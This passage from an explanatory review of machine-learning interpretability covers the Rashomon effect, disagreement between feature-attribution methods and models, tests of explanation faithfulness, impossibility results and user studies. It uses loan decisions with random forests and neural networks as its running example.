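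In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the margin, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they also tended to share the fewest top features. The number of good models therefore does not reliably indicate how much their explanations conflict.

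### Features that nobody recorded

Recording another feature can change the range of importance computed for an existing one. If the lender recorded only income, every error-free model would have to use it, and income's importance would be exactly 0.5. If the lender also recorded savings, income's importance could range from 0 to 0.5.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends the range of importance to allow for missing features. Suppose repayment also depends on having a job, which the lender hasn't recorded. The true relationship is then one function of the recorded features for people with jobs and another for people without. If both functions predict reasonably well for all borrowers, a large enough Rashomon set contains both. The method, UNIVERSE, takes the range of importance over that set and adds margins for sampling error and for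 differences between the two groups.

The analyst must supply two numbers that cannot be estimated from the recorded data: how badly either function might predict for borrowers in general, and how much a feature's importance might differ between the groups. In tests on partly simulated data, the bounds contained the true importance more than 80% of the time, which exceeded the target. But Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the correct values of both numbers, which a lender wouldn't know.

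Donnelly and colleagues' case study concerns an external risk score that banks often buy to assess loan applications. Every near-optimal tree relied on the score. The best tree had an error of 29%, but once they allowed errors of up to 32%, the range included models that didn't need the score, even if importance did not differ between groups. They conclude that other features could easily replace it, but the analysis shows only that a moderately informative missing feature might do so, and a bank would still have to find one. UNIVERSE also needs a Rashomon set to start from, and they leave its extension to neural networks to future work.

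### Comparing forests with networks

Harris and Grzes, in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, explained forests by how often each feature appears on the paths a case follows. For networks, they used sensitivity analysis, which measures the size of the gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

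On simulated data with random labels, the forest methods still favoured some features, because a tree has to split on some feature, while LRP ranked the features about equally. When a single feature determined the label, the forest methods identified it, but LRP had difficulty doing so.

Agreement varied greatly across five real data sets. Most methods agreed on the leading features for predicting the age of abalone, although each model was right only about 55% of the time. On a glaucoma data set with 66 features and 170 cases, the full rankings from forests and networks correlated poorly, but the correlation was much better among the top five features. The remaining features had such small scores that their order was almost random.

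These comparisons change both the model and the method, so they can't show which one causes a difference. The diabetic retinopathy results suggest that the method can be responsible. Sensitivity analysis of the network agreed fairly well with the forest methods, while LRP, applied to the same kind of network, missed two of the three features that the others ranked highest.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used only Shapley attributions and varied the model. The main study compared forests, boosted trees and logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only cases where all the models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5, and 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. A further experiment added neural networks.

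| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| A network and a tree-based model | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that disagreement comes mainly from the class of model. The table supports this better for tree-based and linear models than for networks. Two networks disagree almost as much as a network and a tree-based model do. If an analyst replaces a forest with a network and the explanation changes, retraining the network might change it about as much.

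Models that agree on the predicted class can also differ widely in their predicted probabilities. If one model estimates an applicant's risk at 51% and another at 99%, either estimate leads to a refusal, but the models' Shapley attributions must add up to different totals.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) found even less agreement among networks. They trained models to predict a vehicle's actions from driving scenes and kept those within 5% of the best performance, which left all 100 boosted-tree models and 32 of 116 networks. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the boosted models scored 0.32 and the networks 0.07. These scores correspond to an average rank correlation of about 0.31 between two boosted models and 0.04 between two networks. However, the gap may partly reflect the inputs, because the networks received the whole scene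 and the boosted models received one pair of objects at a time.

### One model and several methods

Explanations can conflict even when the model stays the same. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

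The researchers turned the interviewees' idea of disagreement into six measures. For example, one method might rank income, savings and debts as the top three features, while another ranks income, debts and age. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because they share two of the three features, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only income has the same position in both. Other measures compare the signs of the attributions or the order of all the features.

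On a network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. The methods fell into groups that disagreed strongly with each other. Within groups, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input.

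Much of this conflict arises because the methods define importance differently. The gradient measures how fast the output would change as each feature changes, while integrated gradients measure how much each feature contributed to the output's change from a baseline. For a model that outputs 3·x1 + 2·x2, the gradients are 3 and 2, so x1 ranks first. For a case with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 1, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are 0.3 and 2, so x2 ranks first.

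Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because each method then approximates the truth badly in its own way. This may be part of the reason methods disagree, but the linear example shows that two methods can disagree about a very simple model even when neither uses an approximation.

In a separate study, they showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

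*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model by making agreement between explanation methods part of its training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods conflict. This may confuse users less, but it doesn't address conflicts between models. Several methods could agree that model A uses only income and that model B uses only savings, and the lender would still have to choose between A and B.

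### Repeating the same method

Random sampling can reverse a ranking even when nothing else changes. Suppose the exact Shapley attributions of income and savings are 0.20 and 0.19, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 0.01. Savings would rank first in about 24% of runs. With 100 times as many samples, this would almost never happen.

Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. An exact algorithm removes the problem where one is available. When Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input, the attributions did not vary.

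### When both explanations are right

Conflicting explanations can both be correct if they describe different models. For example, income has a permutation importance of 0.5 in model A and 0 in model B.

Two explanations with opposite signs can also both be right if the methods answer different questions. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described two explanations of a loan denial, in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other, and called this "a clear disagreement". But suppose a model's predicted risk of default falls with age until 50 and then rises slightly. For a 60-year-old applicant, the gradient for age is positive because the risk would be higher if she were a little older. A method that compares her with a baseline age of 20 gives age a negative sign, because her risk is lower than it would be at 20. If the explanations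 reported only the signs, they would seem to contradict each other, though each is right about the comparison it makes.

Two conflicting explanations can't both be right if they are meant to report the same quantity for the same model, case and reference data, and they differ by more than sampling error could explain. For example, if one program gives savings an interventional Shapley attribution of 0 in model A and another gives −0.25 under these conditions, at least one is wrong.

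### When to average over models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (free of ties). For the twin features, income and savings, a faithful ranking puts income first for model A and savings first for model B, so it changes if retraining replaces A with B. Always putting income first is stable but unfaithful to B, and a tie is stable but incomplete.

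Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging Shapley importance over at least 25 models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. If two features' importances differ by Δ on average, and this difference has standard deviation σ across models, their formula gives 2.71 × σ²/Δ² as the number of models needed. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ.

They also argue that forests need this less than boosted trees, because a forest already averages over trees that split on different features. In boosting, whichever of two correlated features the first tree uses can keep most of the credit. Under their assumptions, that feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or about 5.3 times as much when their correlation ρ is 0.9. They argue informally that the imbalance in forests shrinks as the number of trees grows.

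Averaging explanations across models helps when the question is about the data or the training procedure. A lender deciding which records to keep buying shouldn't rely on whichever model one training run happened to produce. Averaging also makes sense when the system itself averages the models' outputs, because the Shapley attributions for the averaged output equal the average of the models' attributions. Permutation importance doesn't have this property. Averaging the importances of models A and B gives each feature 0.25, but model C, which averages their predictions, gives each feature 0.125.

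If the bank uses only one of the models, averaging hides what an applicant needs to know. If the bank rejects her using model A, attributions averaged over A and B would attribute half of the rejection to her savings, which A does not use, so the bank should explain model A to her.

The bank can separately check whether other good models would give the same reason. Thackshanaramana proposes scoring this by the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that agree on a prediction. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth agreed with their explanation 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana would send low-scoring cases to a person instead of reporting any single model's explanation. This is a reasonable precaution if the bank hasn't yet chosen a model. If model A has already made the decision, a low score shows that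 the explanation depends on the choice of model, but a correct explanation of A's decision is still correct.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for networks, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It proposes fixing, before training, which concepts the model has and how to calculate their contributions. Different training runs still produce different parameters, but their explanations use the same concepts and calculation, so people can compare them directly.

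An average can also hide a choice the bank could make deliberately. Arslan and colleagues listed the ten million most accurate trees for one task and compared how often each tree correctly gave positive predictions to two groups. A bank with such a list could look for a tree that treats the groups more equally with little loss of accuracy, and then explain that tree to its applicants.

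## How to tell whether an explanation is right or useful

Once a bank has chosen a model, it still has to check the explanations it gives for that model's decisions. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on, plausible if people find it convincing, and useful if it helps someone do a task better. Each property can occur without the other two:

- Faithful only: Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that just repeats the model's prediction. It is perfectly faithful, but nobody learns anything from it.
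- Plausible only: The bank's claim that model A refused an applicant because of her low savings sounds reasonable, but model A ignores savings.
- Useful only: A faulty program names the account number as the main reason for a refusal. The reason is absurd and false, but a puzzled loan officer reopens the file and finds that someone mistyped the applicant's income.

### Three levels of evaluation

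*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, an experimenter might measure whether doctors make better diagnoses when they see a model's explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those of doctors who receive explanations written by other people. Such experiments give the most direct evidence of usefulness, but they take a lot of experts' time.

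Human-grounded evaluation gives a simplified task to people who need no special training. They might see an explanation and a new case, then guess what the model will predict or what change would reverse its prediction. They might also choose the better of two explanations, though this mostly measures plausibility.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list or the fidelity of a surrogate, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the measure. For example, a lender who chooses a ten-rule list over a twenty-rule list because it is shorter is assuming that shorter lists help loan officers.

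Tests of faithfulness also belong to this third level, because people can say whether an explanation convinces them but usually can't tell whether it accurately describes a model they don't understand.

### Removing the features that an explanation names

If a feature matters to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes several tests based on this idea. A deletion test removes features in order of their stated importance, and a sharp drop in the model's output is evidence for the explanation. An insertion test adds the features back. A third test correlates each feature's stated importance with the effect of removing it. All three need only predictions from the model, so they work unchanged on random forests and neural networks.

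However, as with Shapley attributions, the result depends on what the analyst enters for a missing feature. Suppose model A accepts an applicant with a high income and high savings, and the explanation correctly names income. If the analyst replaces her income with a low one, the prediction changes from 1 to 0 and the explanation passes the test. All borrowers with high savings have high incomes, so if the analyst instead uses the income of another one of them, the prediction stays at 1 and the explanation fails.

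Removal tests can also miss features that can substitute for each other, like the postcode and neighbourhood in the earlier language-model example. If either one is enough for a refusal, removing them one at a time doesn't change the outcome.

Méloux and colleagues analyse the same problem inside a network. Two units, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An analyst who switches off everything except A finds that A reproduces the output perfectly, and the same is true of B. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

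The analyst can settle the question by forcing each unit on or off separately. When the input is on, forcing A off leaves the output on, but an explanation based on A alone predicts that the output turns off. When the input is off, forcing A on turns the output on, but an explanation based on B alone predicts that the output stays off. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts every result.

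Bodria and colleagues also measure stability, or how little an explanation changes between similar cases. Stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness, because a program that gives income as the reason for every applicant's result is perfectly stable regardless of what the model uses. A forest's predictions change abruptly at its cut-offs, so a faithful explanation of a forest may have to change abruptly too.

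### Models with a known answer

An analyst can also test an explanation method on a model people can already understand. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists comparison with logistic regression as a common strategy. Alternatively, the analyst can generate outcomes from a few chosen features, train a forest or network to predict them, and check whether the method finds those features.

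An explanation method that works on a simple model may not work on a complicated one. Boetius and colleagues, for example, found that an estimator of Shapley values that had done well on tree models was much less accurate on some neural networks.

Generated data have a different weakness, because the analyst knows the rule behind the data but not what the trained model learned. If repayment depends only on income but savings always match income, a network might learn model B. An explanation that correctly names savings would then be marked wrong. Even an exact conversion of the network, such as RENTT's, doesn't settle which definition of a feature's contribution is right.

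Careful design can rule out such substitutes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained two networks on images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to recognise the digit and the other the shape. The saliency maps highlighted the object that determined the label. This is good evidence that the maps can identify the right object, but weaker evidence that they identify the right part of it.

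### Random weights and shuffled labels

Outlines in an image can look like a convincing explanation even if they have nothing to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. For a model that computes 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2, the gradient is (0.8, 0.2), so it changes when the weights change. A program that traces the edges in an image would produce the same map whatever the weights were.

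A second test compares maps from a network trained on the real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

The 2021 experiments weakened that conclusion. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images with two objects, so the result depends on the task as well as the method.

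*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to an image model called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this to suggest that the maps show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because any map that depends on the weights can pass, even one that highlights the least important pixels, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

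Shuffling the labels and retraining works on forests as well as networks. A forest has no weights to randomise, but an analyst could keep all the splits and shuffle the predictions stored in the leaves. This would make the forest's predictions worthless and reduce permutation importance on a test set to about zero. Minimal depth would stay the same because it measures only where the splits are, which does not always show what the predictions depend on.

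### Comparing a trained network with 100 random ones

The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for networks. The analyst repeats the entire analysis on randomised copies of the network and computes

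p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none matches the trained one.

They tried this on probes, which predict a property from a network's activations. For each of three tasks, they compared a trained language model with 100 randomised versions.

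| What the probe predicts | Model | Against guessing | Against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia-160m | Much better | The final layers significantly better |

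Probes do well on random networks because these networks preserve much of the information in the input words. Even random weights represent "terrible" and "wonderful" differently, and a probe can learn which representation goes with bad reviews.

In the third task, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained codes for words. Those codes alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the words had passed through all the random layers, a probe could still explain about 38%. The trained model's final layers beat that result by about 25 standard deviations, so training the layers had clearly added something.

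Despite the first result, BERT's layers may add information about sentiment. The advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers, and the test may have missed a real difference. As with any probe, a significant result doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The formula works for a forest too, if the analyst replaces the random networks with forests trained on shuffled labels.

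### When attributions are no better than guessing

A refused applicant may want to know whether saving more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attributions can't reliably answer questions like this. The proof makes two assumptions about the attribution method:

1. It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a set of reference cases.
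2. It is linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Interventional Shapley attributions and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof also makes two assumptions about the setting:

3. The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some reference cases lie outside the range she is asking about.
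4. The class of models is rich enough to include any behaviour inside that range, combined with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

For example, suppose she has $3,000 in savings and asks about amounts between $2,000 and $4,000. The reference cases are two borrowers with $1,000 and $5,000. Two models that use only savings give these scores, with straight lines in between:

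| Savings | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 0.5 and the reference borrowers an average of 0.3, so savings get an attribution of 0.2 in both. But saving another $1,000 would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second, and nobody can tell from the attribution alone which model she faces.

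Changing the scores at $1,000 and $5,000 could produce any other attribution without affecting the range she cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any attribution and any behaviour within the range, some model in the class has both. Therefore, if a rule based on attributions recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, it must also call some falling model "rising" at least 80% of the time. Someone who ignored the attributions and said "rising" 80% of the time would do as well.

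This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on models trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Shapley attributions and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

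The attribution of 0.2 correctly compares the applicant with the reference borrowers, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what would happen if she saved more.

### Which models and questions escape

For linear models, attribution methods recover how the output responds to each feature. The gradient, by definition, gives the output's response to very small changes in the features, but Shapley attributions and integrated gradients can still get this response wrong.

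For larger changes, the analyst can query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time, with no false positives. Ten features that can change together require about 20,000 queries. But if the applicant has a specific amount in mind, such as $4,000, the bank needs only one query.

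The theorem doesn't directly cover forests, since it assumes the models can follow sloping lines. An analyst who has the trees can also answer the applicant's question exactly. If the applicant's other features stay fixed, the output can change only at a savings cut-off, so one query between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs is enough.

Shapley attributions for trees have a related limit. Günther and colleagues held them to the same standard as gradients, which is that an explanation should let a user rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases. Shapley attributions can't do this if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, because a deep tree can put any other case in its own tiny leaf without changing the attributions. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. The attributions become informative if the user knows the maximum depth, because that limits the number of leaves.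 A tree three levels deep, for example, has at most eight.

They prove a similar result for two features that always agree, as in the twin-feature example. Interventional attributions can then be uninformative about new cases of the same kind, even if the model is fairly simple, because they can take any values depending on the model's outputs for feature combinations that never occur. The attributions still distinguish model A from model B, but those models differ only on applicants the lender has never seen.

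This standard is demanding because the user must rule something out with certainty. A user who assumes that training rarely produces such strange models could learn more.

Attributions can be inadequate even when the class of models is restricted. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features rather than to individual features.

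### User studies of forest methods

Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations of random forests help people. Haddouchi and Berrado found user studies in only eight of the 59 papers they surveyed.

Four of these studies tested whether explanations helped people with a background in machine learning understand and validate a forest's predictions. They had 10, 13, 15 and 46 participants. Three others recruited 33, 34 and 42 people online without that background and tested which explanations best matched human intuition. One of these three was the fever-and-cough experiment by Lundberg and colleagues. Agreement with intuition is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true or improves decisions.

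"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" introduced LIME. It tested whether explanations helped 100 people recruited online choose the better classifier and improve a classifier by removing features. In another experiment, 27 graduate students tried to work out when a classifier would fail. None of these classifiers was a random forest. LIME runs on any model, but its explanations may not help people equally with every model, and Haddouchi and Berrado say that the findings need checking on other models.

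### Whether simpler models help people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. They all saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any differences came from how the researchers presented the model.

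People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see this coefficient lowered the price less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices more typical of the United States.

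The researchers suspected that people had overlooked the strange layout because there was so much information on the screen. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

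These results are consistent with Rudin's point that a readable model gives true reasons, but they show that people may not use those reasons well. A lender who adopts a readable model should probably also flag unusual applications. However, the participants were lay people pricing apartments, and an experienced loan officer might notice more.

### What a fair comparison would require

The "black box" in these experiments was a linear regression with its coefficients hidden, so the results don't show whether people would do better with a forest or a network.

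Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would show how well people perform that task using that method. For example, one cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helps doctors identify young patients with pneumonia. Filling the whole table would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real application, but researchers could begin with one task.

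To compare an explanation method on a forest and a network, researchers would first need two models with similar accuracy, and then cases where both models make the same prediction, including some where both are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose most of the apartments in their study so that the two-feature and eight-feature models agreed.

The experiment would randomly assign people to a model and a type of explanation. Some should see only the prediction, and others should see an explanation written by a person. The experiment should measure the quality of people's decisions rather than how much they like the explanations. A separate test of faithfulness would help show whether a bad result came from false explanations or from true ones that people couldn't use.

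The groups would have to be large. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used about 250 people per group in their first experiment, which they designed to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. With two models and four conditions each, groups of that size would require 2,000 participants.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Participants in the LIME experiments never saw an explanation of a forest, and participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw only linear regressions. The tests of BELLA used both a forest and a network, but they compared the explanations, not the decisions people made with them.
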